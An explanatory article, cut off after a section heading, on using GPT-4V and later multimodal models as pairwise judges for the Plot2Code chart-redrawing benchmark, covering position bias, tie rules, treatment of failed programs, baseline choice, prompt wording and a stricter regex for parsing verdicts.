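# Pairwise comparison of generated images with GPT-4V as judge: swapping positions and counting ties

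## The task: judging a generated image against a reference

Pairwise comparison ranks AI models by having a judge look at two outputs for the same task and pick the better one. When the outputs are images, the judge can be an AI model if it accepts pictures as well as text (a multimodal model). *Plot2Code* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. The target is a figure with red, blue and green box plots, some of them notched. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini-Pro, each wrote a program to redraw it, and the judge has to pick the drawing closer to the target. One drawing has the right colours, titles and axis labels. In the other, every box is blue and the titles and labels are missing.

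That pair is easy to judge, but many are harder, and asking people to judge every pair each time a new model comes out is slow. So Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to judge instead. GPT-4V had also made one of the two drawings, which is a separate concern.

The *judge* is the model that evaluates, here GPT-4V or a later multimodal model. The *reference image* is the target, which Plot2Code calls the ground truth. A *candidate* is one of the two generated images, and a *slot* is its position in the prompt, either first (labeled A) or second (labeled B). In *single scoring*, the judge receives one candidate and scores it. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two and either picks the better one or rates them equally good. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests GPT-4V on both methods.

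In pairwise comparison, unlike single scoring, a judge may prefer one position regardless of which image is in it. This is called *position bias*. In the extreme case, a judge answers "A" every time, so the model the experimenter put first always wins.

### What Plot2Code asks for

*Plot2Code* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can look at a plot and write code that reproduces it. For the first version, the researchers collected 841 blocks of code from the public example gallery of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. They kept pages with a single block of code that produced a plot, which left 529 plots with their code. They then removed animations and interactive figures and picked 132 plots by hand. These plots contain 293 subplots in total, with up to 18 in one figure, and an average of 23 pieces of text per plot. The researchers later added 150 plots from the Python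 version of another library, plotly, and 86 from its R version, for a total of 368.

In *direct asking*, a model gets only the image of the plot. In *conditional asking*, it also gets a written description, which GPT-4 produced from the original code with instructions to include the data and the figure's appearance but none of the code. Models that cannot process images get only the description. Adding the description makes the generated figures much more similar to the reference but makes the code slightly less likely to run. With it, Gemini-Pro's average rating rose from 5.06 to 7.10 out of 10, while the share of its programs that ran fell from 68.2% to 55.3%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra requirements make working code harder to write.

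The plots come from a public gallery, so a model may have trained on the code it has to reproduce. The paper lists this among the benchmark's limitations.

Three numbers describe a model's performance before any head-to-head comparison.

The *code pass rate* is the share of plots for which the model's program runs and draws an image.

The *text-match ratio* checks the words in the picture. Two pieces of text match if their wording is identical and exp(−d/100) exceeds 0.8, where d is the distance between their positions after rescaling, so d must be below about 22. The ratio is the number of matches divided by the number of matches plus unmatched pieces, so in the project's published code, TencentARC's *Plot2Code Benchmark*, surplus text lowers the ratio as much as missing text does. The paper describes reading the text off the image with character recognition. The published code takes it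 straight from matplotlib's internal objects, which is cleaner but measures something different.

For the *GPT-4V rating*, the judge sees the reference and a single candidate, writes a short explanation covering colours, shapes, positions and general appearance, and gives the candidate a score from 1 to 10.

The last two numbers cover only programs that ran. *CharTide* (2026), a later project on the same task, points out that this inflates the scores of models whose code often fails. In conditional asking, GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus both average 7.68, with pass rates of 81.8% and 78.0%. If every failure is scored as zero, their averages drop to about 6.3 and 6.0, and Gemini-Pro's drops from 7.10 to 3.9. Whether a failure should score zero is debatable, but a rating quoted without its pass rate can be very misleading.

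### Why running code and matching pixels fall short

Ordinary coding benchmarks run the program against tests and record pass or fail. That isn't enough here, because a program can run without errors and still draw the wrong thing. One plot in the benchmark has three panels, each with a sine curve running up the page. Working from the image alone, GPT-4V wrote a program that ran without errors but drew the curves running across the page. As judge, GPT-4V rated the result 3, but the explanation it wrote covered sharper peaks and wider panels, not the ninety-degree turn. When GPT-4V was given the written description, it drew the curves in the right direction, and the rating was 9.

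The obvious alternative is to compare the images numerically. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences between the two images, so lower is better. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and higher is better. Both work poorly on plots. Two plots usually share a white background and a general layout, so most of their pixels match whatever the data look like. A thin line that has shifted by a few pixels, however, counts as wrong along its whole length.

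Wu and colleagues show two drawings of the same reference. The first has an MSE of 0.089 and an SSIM of 0.776, and the second has an MSE of 0.074 and an SSIM of 0.781. GPT-4V rated them 3 and 9. Both pixel measures correctly rank the second drawing as better, but by margins too small to suggest that one is poor and the other nearly perfect.

Checking the parts of a chart instead of its pixels can also miss errors. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a chart-drawing model with a reward that compared chart type, layout, text and colour with the original. They show a chart that earned the full reward of 1 even though some of its text was printed on top of other text. It had all the right elements, but a reader could not have used it. They think no metric fully captures both the look and the meaning of a chart, and they combined the rule-based reward with a score from a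 multimodal model.

### A test of five measures

To back up their choice of metrics, Wu and colleagues tested whether each one could tell a good group of images from a bad group. The good images came from GPT-4V and the bad ones from Mini-Gemini-2B, a small open model. Besides MSE, SSIM, text match and the GPT-4V rating, they included the CLIP score, which measures how close two images lie in the internal representation of CLIP, a network that learned to pair images with captions. For each measure they computed

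t = (X̄₁ − X̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where X̄ is a group's average, s² its variance and n the number of images in it. The value t is the gap between the averages in units of its own sampling error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ, and the authors took anything below 0.05 as a real difference.

| Measure | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | −1.24 | 0.22 |
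| SSIM | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| CLIP score | 4.23 | 0.00012 |
| Text-match ratio | 5.69 | 0.00000096 |
| GPT-4V rating | 9.07 | 0.000000000012 |

The two pixel measures, MSE and SSIM, failed the significance test, and the other three measures passed, the GPT-4V rating by the widest margin. This is decent evidence against relying on MSE or SSIM, but they may still carry some information. Both gaps were in the expected direction, and the t and p values together imply only about 46 images in total, so a larger sample might have made the gaps significant.

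The test is much weaker evidence for the judge than the tiny p-value suggests. The authors picked the two groups because they differed so much. With direct asking, GPT-4V's drawings average 6.48 and Mini-Gemini-2B's average 1.96, a difference most people would easily see. A measure can separate two such groups on average and still be no better than chance at ordering two decent drawings of the same plot, which is mostly what pairwise comparison requires. The better group also came from GPT-4V, the judge itself, which further weakens the evidence.

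Close pairs have probably become more common since. *From Charts to Code* (2025) lists Plot2Code among the saturated benchmarks, where strong models score too near the top for the scores to separate them. Researchers still use it. *RealChart2Code* (2026) ran 14 models on it, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

### The whole procedure

For two models and a set of reference images, the comparison in Plot2Code goes like this:

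1. Give both models the same reference image, with the same description if the setting is conditional asking, and collect the code that each one writes.
2. Run the code and save the drawings. Keep only the references for which both programs drew something.
3. Show the judge the reference image, then the first model's candidate in slot A and the second model's in slot B, and ask which is more similar to the reference.
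4. Ask again in a fresh prompt with the two candidates swapped.
5. Give a model the win only if the judge chose its candidate both times, and record anything else as a tie. Plot2Code took this both-orders rule from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for chatbots.
6. Count wins, ties and losses over all the references, and check a sample of the verdicts against human judgments.

For the box plots at the start, the judge picked the same drawing in both orders, so that pair counts as a win.

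### The judge, and what became of it

GPT-4V was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could take images as input. TencentARC's scripts for single scoring and pairwise comparison both call it as gpt-4-vision-preview and set its temperature to 0, which minimizes random variation between runs.

According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company announced that model's retirement on 6 June 2024, the month after the first version of Plot2Code came out, closed it to new users on 17 June, and shut it down on 6 December. The benchmark's judge had therefore been offline for almost five months when the benchmark appeared in conference proceedings in the spring of 2025. The word "preview" in the model's name suggested it might be retired quickly, since OpenAI's current policy allows it to retire preview models on as little as two weeks' notice.

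OpenAI recommended GPT-4o as the replacement, and *Plot2Code* is now mostly used with substitute judges of that kind. *ViCo* (2026), for instance, reports ratings from judges such as GPT-4o. OpenAI also scheduled the first GPT-4o snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and its November 2026 schedule lists the two remaining snapshots for shutdown on 14 January 2027. *CharTide*, from April 2026, used the first snapshot to score ChartMimic, a similar chart-redrawing benchmark, so that part of its evaluation could be repeated with the same judge for only about six months.

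Anyone can still repeat the procedure, but not the original measurement. A rating of 7.68 from GPT-4V may not be equivalent to a 7.68 from GPT-4o, because the two models may be strict about different things, and the same goes for a share of wins. The safe course is to run every model in the comparison again under the new judge, as *CharTide* did on Plot2Code, instead of copying old numbers from other papers. *PrismaCoder* (2026) keeps each benchmark's official judge so that its results stay comparable with published ones, but it had to score ChartMimic with GPT-5.5 because the original GPT-4o was no longer available.

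The pairwise script saves the judge's choice and full explanation for each order of the two images to a file. With those files, anyone could recount the results under a different tie rule without running the judge again, but the repository's settings exclude the folder that holds them.

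## Choosing comparison over scoring, and selecting the pairs

Plot2Code includes both ratings and pairwise comparisons, so anyone reusing it has to decide whether the comparisons are worth the extra calls to the judge, and then which pairs of images to count.

### The price of comparing

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tradeoff between scoring answers and comparing them. A judge that scores one answer at a time may miss small differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift if someone replaces the judge model. Comparisons should do better on both problems. But n models make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

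Suppose 10 models each draw all 132 matplotlib plots. Scoring takes one call per drawing, or 1,320 calls. Comparing every pair of models takes 11,880 calls, because there are 45 pairs of models, each with 132 pairs of drawings, and each pair of drawings is judged in both orders. Using one model as a baseline and comparing the other nine only with it reduces this to 2,376 calls.

| Design | Calls for 10 models | Extra calls for an eleventh |
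|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | 1,320 | 132 |
| One baseline, both orders | 2,376 | 264 |
| All pairs, both orders | 11,880 | 2,640 |

With 50 models, scoring would take 6,600 calls and comparing all pairs would take 323,400. The difference in cost is a bit larger than the difference in calls, because a comparison prompt contains three images and a scoring prompt contains two.

For text, the extra calls improved agreement with humans fairly little. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers by both comparison and scoring, then checked its judgments against those of human experts. With ties excluded, both methods agreed with the experts 85% of the time on first-turn answers. With ties included, comparison agreed 66% of the time and scoring 60%, partly because scoring produced more ties. The experts agreed with each other only 63% of the time when ties were included. MT-Bench's main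 results therefore come from single scoring, which the researchers preferred because it scales.

### Where comparison does better

The case for comparing is stronger for images. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, a small open model, to both score and compare the images in pairs for which people had already picked the better one. On EditScore-Bench, a set of edited images, the model matched the human choice 58.3% of the time when scoring and 83.7% when comparing.

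Ties explain nearly half of that gap. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge gave the better image a higher score in 58.3% of pairs, a lower score in 18.2%, and the same score in 23.5%. Li and colleagues count equal scores as misses. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would have raised scoring accuracy to about 70%. The rest of the gap suggests that the judge tells images apart better when it sees both together.

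The same judge also improved on generated images (from 49.1% to 60.5%) and on videos (from 57.0% to 61.5%), and two other open judges improved as well. The paper claims that comparison wins universally, but in its own results UnifiedReward, a version of the same judge that other researchers had fine-tuned for evaluation, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench when comparing instead of scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.5% there, but only by scoring, so its result doesn't show that the small open model is the better judge.

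Comparison was also more stable than scoring. The researchers ran the judge five times on the same inputs and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They first turned the scores into "better", "worse" or "tie", so that a change in score mattered only if it changed the outcome. Alpha was 0.58 for scoring and 0.71 for comparison on EditScore-Bench, and 0.73 and 0.86 on GenAI-Bench. Plot2Code sets its judge's temperature to 0, so comparison probably improves its stability less.

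In the most quoted result, Li and colleagues ranked seven image-editing models by their average scores and by their results in pairwise comparisons, then checked both rankings against LMArena, a public site where people vote between the outputs of two anonymous models. The rank correlation with LMArena, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.36 for scoring and 0.86 for comparison. The top four models' average scores differed by less than half a point, and scoring placed Google's Nano Banana, the voters' favourite of the seven, fourth.

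This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. Seven models are very few for a correlation, and the judge changed along with the method, since the scores came from GPT-4.1 and the comparisons from Qwen3-VL 8B. The task also differs from Plot2Code's because an editing judge has an instruction and a source image but no picture of the correct result, and having that picture might make scoring easier.

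Seeing two candidates together may help the judge more than being asked to name a winner. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers written answers in 47 languages, judges saw two answers together but gave each its own grade. These grades predicted human preferences up to 18 percentage points better than grades for answers shown alone. Showing the judge three graded examples before it scored a single answer closed only a little of the gap.

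### Where comparison does worse

Putting two answers side by side can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred. They then told a model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared answers and 9% when it scored them individually. The comparisons already combined both orders, so swapping doesn't protect against this. Larger judges didn't do clearly better, with average flip rates under comparison staying between 32% and 38% for open models from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

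One explanation is that scores are too coarse for style to change them. When two answers both followed all of their formatting instructions, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A judge that gives both answers the same high score would also miss a small real difference between them.

But coarseness can't be the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also made the worse answer break one or more of its three instructions while sounding confident. Scoring still ranked the better answer first about as often as before, but comparison became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. They took the verdict from the probabilities of the possible answers, without asking for an explanation first. Plot2Code has the judge explain first, which might help.

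Both sets of findings can be right, because they concern different kinds of pairs. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the two methods on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on 319 trick pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Trick pairs, scoring | Trick pairs, comparison |
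|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Every judge did better on ordinary pairs when comparing and on trick pairs when scoring. The penalty for comparing on trick pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for current judges. The flip rates that Tripathi's team found in models with about 70 billion parameters are a reason not to count on a small penalty.

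Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but picked it anyway. To address this, they have the judge write notes on each answer separately, then use the notes to compare the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% on the trick pairs, but lowered it from 67% to 64% on the ordinary ones. The notes are reusable, so they would add only 1,320 calls in the 10-model example.

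These experiments all used text. The equivalent case in Plot2Code would pair a plot that has the right colours and fonts but the wrong data with an accurate plot in matplotlib's default style. It is hard to guess from results on confident prose how often a judge would prefer the inaccurate plot.

According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), a reward model (a model whose scores steer the training of an image generator) led to better-looking images when it had learned from ratings of single images than when it had learned from pairs. This result is about training a judge, so it offers little guidance on how to prompt one. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using about 4,000 pairs to refine a judge that scores one image at a time. After this training, the judge needs only one call per image.

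For Plot2Code, comparison seems worthwhile when two models are close and neither has been trained against this kind of judge. It is unnecessary when the gap is large. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models widened. A sensible plan is to score everything once and then compare only the models whose scores are close. If a developer has trained a model against this kind of judge, its wins are more suspect, and the separate scores are a useful check.

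### Drawings that don't exist

The second decision is what to do when a model's program fails. TencentARC's published code gives each program 30 seconds. If the program crashes or runs out of time, the code saves a completely white image instead. The pairwise script skips any plot with a white image and divides each model's wins by the number of pairs left, so a failure doesn't count against the model.

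An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models, Steady and Flaky, are asked to draw the same 100 plots. Steady draws all of them, while Flaky draws 40 and its program crashes on the other 60. On the 40 plots that both draw, Flaky wins 20, ties 10 and loses 10.

| Counting rule | Flaky wins | Ties | Steady wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the failures (40 pairs) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Count a failure as a loss (100 pairs) | 20% | 10% | 70% |

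Under the published rule, Flaky wins twice as often as Steady, though anyone who needed 100 plots would be much better off with Steady. The bias could be larger in practice, because programs are more likely to crash on complicated plots. The remaining pairs would then be mostly of easy plots, and Steady would get no credit for drawing the hard ones well.

This isn't rare in the results Wu and colleagues report. With the written description, GPT-4V drew 108 of the 132 plots and Gemini-Pro drew 73, so at least 35 plots that GPT-4V drew are left out of the comparison because Gemini-Pro didn't draw them. Single scoring also leaves out failures, but only the model's own. A comparison also leaves out the plots its opponent failed to draw, so each model is compared with GPT-4V on a different set of plots. If one model has a 30% win rate and another has 35%, the difference may partly reflect which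 plots were compared.

The simplest fix is to count a failure as a loss, and a plot that both models failed as a tie. If both models drew a share b of the plots, a model won a share w of those, and it alone drew a further share a, its overall win rate is

W = b·w + a.

For Steady that is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.70. Every model then has the same denominator, and crashing no longer helps.

W has a drawback because it mixes two abilities, writing code that runs and drawing a good chart. A program that fails over one missing import counts the same as a badly wrong chart. Some failures may not be the model's fault, because the repository fixes matplotlib at version 3.8.4 and code written for another version can crash there. The alternative is to keep the published win rate and print both pass rates and the number of pairs beside it. This separates the two abilities, but readers who look only at the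 win rate will still be misled. Both versions come from the same saved files, so there is little reason to report only one.

### One fixed opponent

Plot2Code compares the other models with a single baseline, GPT-4V with its default prompt. This takes fewer calls and works well for questions about GPT-4V itself. From these comparisons, Wu and colleagues concluded that seeing the image helps, because GPT-4V draws better plots than the text-only GPT-4, and that telling GPT-4V to think step by step doesn't help further.

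Ranking the other models is harder because they are never compared with each other. If one wins 30% of its comparisons with GPT-4V and another wins 20%, the first might still lose a direct comparison, because a judge's preferences aren't always consistent. Using two Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues found that in 8% to 11% of samples, the judge preferred one answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third.

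The strength of the baseline also matters. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 language models in turn as the baseline on 750 text prompts, and checked each resulting ranking against the one from comparing all pairs. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.96. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, with 0.82. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models ranked against each other. Very weak baselines also did badly. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

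Even with a good baseline, many comparisons don't help separate two models. On average, two models got different verdicts on 61% of prompts against the most informative baseline, and on 45% against o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one model does better on 65% of the prompts that separate it from a rival, it takes 110 prompts with the most informative baseline and 149 with o3. If it does better on only 60%, it takes at least 251. With 132 plots, a baseline comparison can reliably separate two models only when the gap between them is large.

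GPT-4V was a questionable baseline by this standard. In 2024 it was at or near the top of Plot2Code, and it also judged its own drawings, which could have lowered every rival's win rate. It would probably be too weak a baseline for current models, since two models that both beat it on nearly every plot would look equal. The original baseline is also hard to reuse, because GPT-4V is offline and TencentARC's repository doesn't include GPT-4V's drawings.

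A new study therefore needs a new baseline, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mid-ranked model. The single scores are good enough to find one. With three models or fewer, they advise against using a baseline. On Plot2Code, a baseline would save relatively few calls, since comparing all three pairs on 132 plots takes 792 calls and using a baseline takes 528.

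## Writing the judge's prompt and reading its verdict

For each comparison, TencentARC's script sends GPT-4V a single message. It begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant whose image is more similar to the ground truth, considering colours, shapes, positions and overall appearance. The ground truth, the image from "assistant A" and the image from "assistant B" follow in that order, each under a one-line label. The message ends with a request for a short explanation and then a verdict of `[[A]]`, `[[B]]` or, for a tie, `[[C]]`.

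The labels improve on the scoring script, which sends the reference and the candidate one after the other without marking which is which. Three images would be easier to mix up, and a mix-up could reverse the verdict.

Wu and colleagues' appendix prints this message only up to the warning about order, so it leaves out the verdict format and the tie option. This is probably a copying slip, since the scoring prompt in the same appendix does include its format. The prompt in the code is the better one to copy, because a judge rebuilt from the paper will return prose with no marked verdict, and readers of the paper may assume that the judge always has to pick a winner.

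### Naming what to look at

Most of the wording comes from MT-Bench, where the prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Wu and colleagues replaced these with visual qualities but left the goal slightly unclear. They ask the judge to evaluate the "quality" of the images, to choose the "more similar" one, and to answer `[[A]]` if assistant A is "better". These criteria usually favor the same image, but they can conflict when a candidate improves on the reference. For example, a candidate that moves a legend off the data it covered in the reference is a better chart but less similar to the reference. Writing "closer to the reference image" throughout would fix this.

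The list of features also leaves out text, data values and axis ranges. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V's rating doesn't account for details such as text, so they added the text-match ratio, but the pairwise comparison doesn't use it.

More specific criteria might help. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen et al., 2023) used GPT-4V to compare models' answers to 420 questions about images, and volunteers wrote one to three criteria for each question. For a question about a woman's height, one criterion was that the estimate should fall between 165 and 175 cm. On a sample of 252 comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of four human evaluators 82.8% of the time without the criteria and 88.0% with them.

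That gain is less reliable than it looks. The percentages cover only the comparisons the researchers counted as valid, 186 without criteria and 167 with them. The judge therefore matched the majority 154 times without criteria and 147 times with them. The paper also reports agreement with each of the four evaluators twice. Adding criteria raises all four figures in the main text but lowers all four in the appendix. Many of the criteria also reveal the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a general list like Plot2Code's would perform.

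The idea would be easy to try on Plot2Code, which already has a written description of every plot. A line from the description, such as "three panels, with each curve running up the page", would point the judge to the error in the rotated sine curves that GPT-4V missed in its explanation.

### Showing the reference

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when shown a correct answer. They had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to 10 mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 judgments in total, and counted a failure whenever it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem itself before judging, and 3 times when it solved the problem separately and was then shown that solution as a reference.

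GPT-4 could solve some of these problems but got them wrong after reading the candidates' answers. One question asked for the total price of three sets of books costing $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 answered $280 on its own. When it acted as the judge, with an answer of $295 in the prompt, it wrote out the same three amounts but added them up to $295.

The drop from 14 failures to 3 is hard to attribute to chance, but 20 judgments are too few to show that a reference works better than solving the problem first. Plot2Code needs a reference to judge similarity, and its reference is more reliable than the one in this experiment because it is the actual target rather than the judge's own attempt.

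Plot2Code took its wording from MT-Bench's default prompt, which has no reference, so its judge begins by comparing the two candidates with each other. MT-Bench's prompt with a reference has the judge begin by comparing both answers with the reference and identifying any mistakes. It would be safer for Plot2Code to borrow this approach and have the judge list how each candidate differs from the reference before choosing.

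### Explaining before choosing

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first; otherwise it can only justify a choice already made.

It is less clear that explaining first makes the verdict more accurate. The mathematics experiment doesn't show that it does, because the default prompt that failed 14 times already asked for an explanation before the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this more directly on text in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

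Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each. The written verdict doesn't show these probabilities, so a judge that is 51% sure of A looks the same as one that is 99% sure. Wang and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and read the results in two ways. In the first, they used the written verdicts and counted a contradiction as a tie. In the second, they averaged each candidate's probability over the two orders and picked the candidate with the higher average. If a candidate gets a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the written verdicts contradict each other and count as a tie, but the candidate wins under averaging with 0.65.

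The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Written verdict, explanation first | Written verdict, no explanation | Probabilities, explanation first | Probabilities, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 53.8 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
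| Prometheus 2 7B | 59.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The three small judges did better when they explained before giving a verdict. GPT-4o did slightly worse that way here but slightly better on MT-Bench, by 0.7 points with written verdicts and 1.4 with probabilities. Wang and colleagues recommend having large judges compare without explaining, but that seems too strong given such small and inconsistent differences.

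They do show that explaining first has drawbacks. It makes a judge almost certain of its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right, and it makes severe position bias more common. They measured certainty by the standard deviation of the verdict, which is 0 for complete certainty and 0.5 for a coin flip. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. With so little variation, averaging can't help much, which fits the small gain from 88.4% to 88.6% in the table.

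For Plot2Code, the explanation still seems worth keeping, mainly because people can read it to check whether the judge identified the differences that matter. If the judge's provider offers token probabilities, a small trial without explanations would also be worthwhile.

### Telling the judge to ignore the order

After asking for the explanation, the script tells the judge to avoid bias and not to let the order of the responses influence its decision. MT-Bench's prompt has nearly the same sentence, yet GPT-4 still gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of pairs when Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers. They didn't test a prompt without the sentence, so it may help a little but clearly isn't enough.

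One reason is that the judge cannot check whether it is following its instructions, because it sees only one order per call and can generate a plausible reason for either choice. In one of MT-Bench's examples, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 gave greater detail as its reason for choosing the first answer. After the swap, it gave the same reason for choosing the other answer, which was now first.

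The MT-Bench prompt also included an instruction not to favour certain names, but this didn't always work either. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs. This fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so much of the apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

Worked examples improved GPT-4's consistency more than instructions did. With three sample judgments in the prompt, one for each possible verdict, GPT-4 was consistent on 77.5% of pairs, up from 65%. The longer prompt cost four times as much, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. In Plot2Code, three examples would add nine images to every call.

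### Offering a tie or forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of verdicts the judge could choose from. When Llama 3.1 8B explained first and they used its written verdict, adding a tie option to a forced choice cut accuracy from 68.9% to 56.7% on RewardBench and from 76.2% to 57.5% on MT-Bench. When they averaged probabilities instead, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. A five-way scale, with "slightly better" and "significantly better" on each side of the tie, did worse still. They conclude that forced choice works best overall.

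The test favours forced choice, though, because a tie was never the right verdict. Every RewardBench pair has a better answer, and accuracy on MT-Bench was measured only on pairs where the human judges all preferred the same answer. The results show that a small judge can use the tie option to avoid choosing when there is a real difference, but they don't cover pairs of equally good candidates.

Some pairs in Plot2Code are probably equally good. If the judge has to pick a winner, its choice will depend on the slot or on some trivial detail. Swapping the candidates exposes a choice based on the slot. But if the choice depends on a detail, such as a slightly thicker line, the judge may pick the same candidate both times and turn a meaningless difference into a win. Zheng and colleagues found that judges always called a tie between two identical answers, so judges can use the tie option properly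 in the simplest case. Sending the same drawing in both slots is a quick way to test this with a new image judge.

Ge and colleagues let their judge answer "unable to decide" only if a question had a definite answer that both candidates got right or both got wrong, or if both answers had serious factual errors or ethical problems. The judge also had to say which of these applied. The second exception would work poorly for plots, because one of two poor drawings can still be clearly closer to the reference. But restricting ties seems sensible, with the judge allowed to declare one only when it can find no visible difference that matters.

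If the judge's verdicts will be checked against human ratings, the judge should also be given the same options as the human raters. Wu and colleagues let their raters call the two images close in similarity, but gave the judge a tie as its third option. A rater with a slight preference might still call the images "close", while the judge would report the same preference as a win.

### Turning the reply into a label

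Finally, the script reduces the reply to a label. It records A if `[[A]]` appears anywhere in the text. Otherwise it looks for `[[B]]`, then for `[[C]]`, and records an error if it finds none of them.

This goes wrong when the judge mentions `[[A]]` on the way to a different conclusion, as in this invented reply:

> On colour alone the verdict would be A. But its boxes have no notches and the title is missing, while assistant B has both.
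>
> Final verdict: B

The script records A. A judge that repeats the instructions before answering, listing all three options, would also get an A every time.

Asking in both orders doesn't reliably catch a misread verdict. Suppose the judge prefers the same drawing both times, but mentions `[[A]]` in its reply when that drawing is in slot B, and the script takes this as the verdict. The script then records one win for each candidate, so a clear win becomes a tie and the judge appears to favour the first slot. If the judge instead chose slot B both times, the result should be a tie, but misreading one verdict as `[[A]]` would produce a false win, because the judge would seem to have chosen the same drawing twice.

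Such replies are probably rare, because a judge usually writes the marker only once. Anyone with the saved replies can check by counting those with more than one marker.

TencentARC's scoring script has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a score only if "Rating:" comes directly before the bracketed number. The prompt describes the format as just the bracketed rating, but its example includes "Rating:", so a judge could follow the description and still have its score left out of the average.

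A safer parser for comparisons reads only the last line and accepts it only if it contains nothing but a verdict:

```python
import re

def read_verdict(reply):
    text = reply.replace("*", "").strip()
    pattern = r"^(Final verdict: )?\[\[([ABC])\]\]\.?\Z"
    match = re.search(pattern, text, re.MULTILINE)
    if match is None:
        return "error"
    return {"A": "A", "B": "B", "C": "tie"}[match.group(2)]
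```

It returns B for the reply above. Removing the asterisks handles verdicts in bold. The prompt also has to change to ask for the verdict alone on the last line, much as Ge and colleagues do.

A simpler fix would be to take the last marker anywhere in the reply. That also handles the example, but it fails if the judge gives its verdict and then explains why it didn't choose `[[A]]`. It can also fail if the reply hits a length limit before the verdict, since the last marker might then be a passing mention. The stricter parser returns an error in both cases, and the experimenter can ask again.

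How often a judge breaks the verdict format depends on the model. In Zheng and colleagues' test of position bias, GPT-4 never did, while GPT-3.5 did in 2.5% of cases with the same prompt. Wang and colleagues found that their small judges often left out the brackets, so they wrote those judges a prompt without them. The researchers recorded a tie when they could find no verdict in a comparison. Such replies are better counted separately from ties, because a missing verdict doesn't mean that the judge found the two candidates equal.

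## How much the order of the images changes the verdict

A prompt can tell the judge to ignore the order of the candidates, but only swapping them and asking again shows whether it does. The *consistency rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same candidate, or calls a tie, both times. The remaining pairs show whether the judge has a position bias or is merely unstable. If it picks slot A on about half of them and slot B on the other half, its verdicts are unstable but don't favour either slot overall.

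### The 2023 test on text

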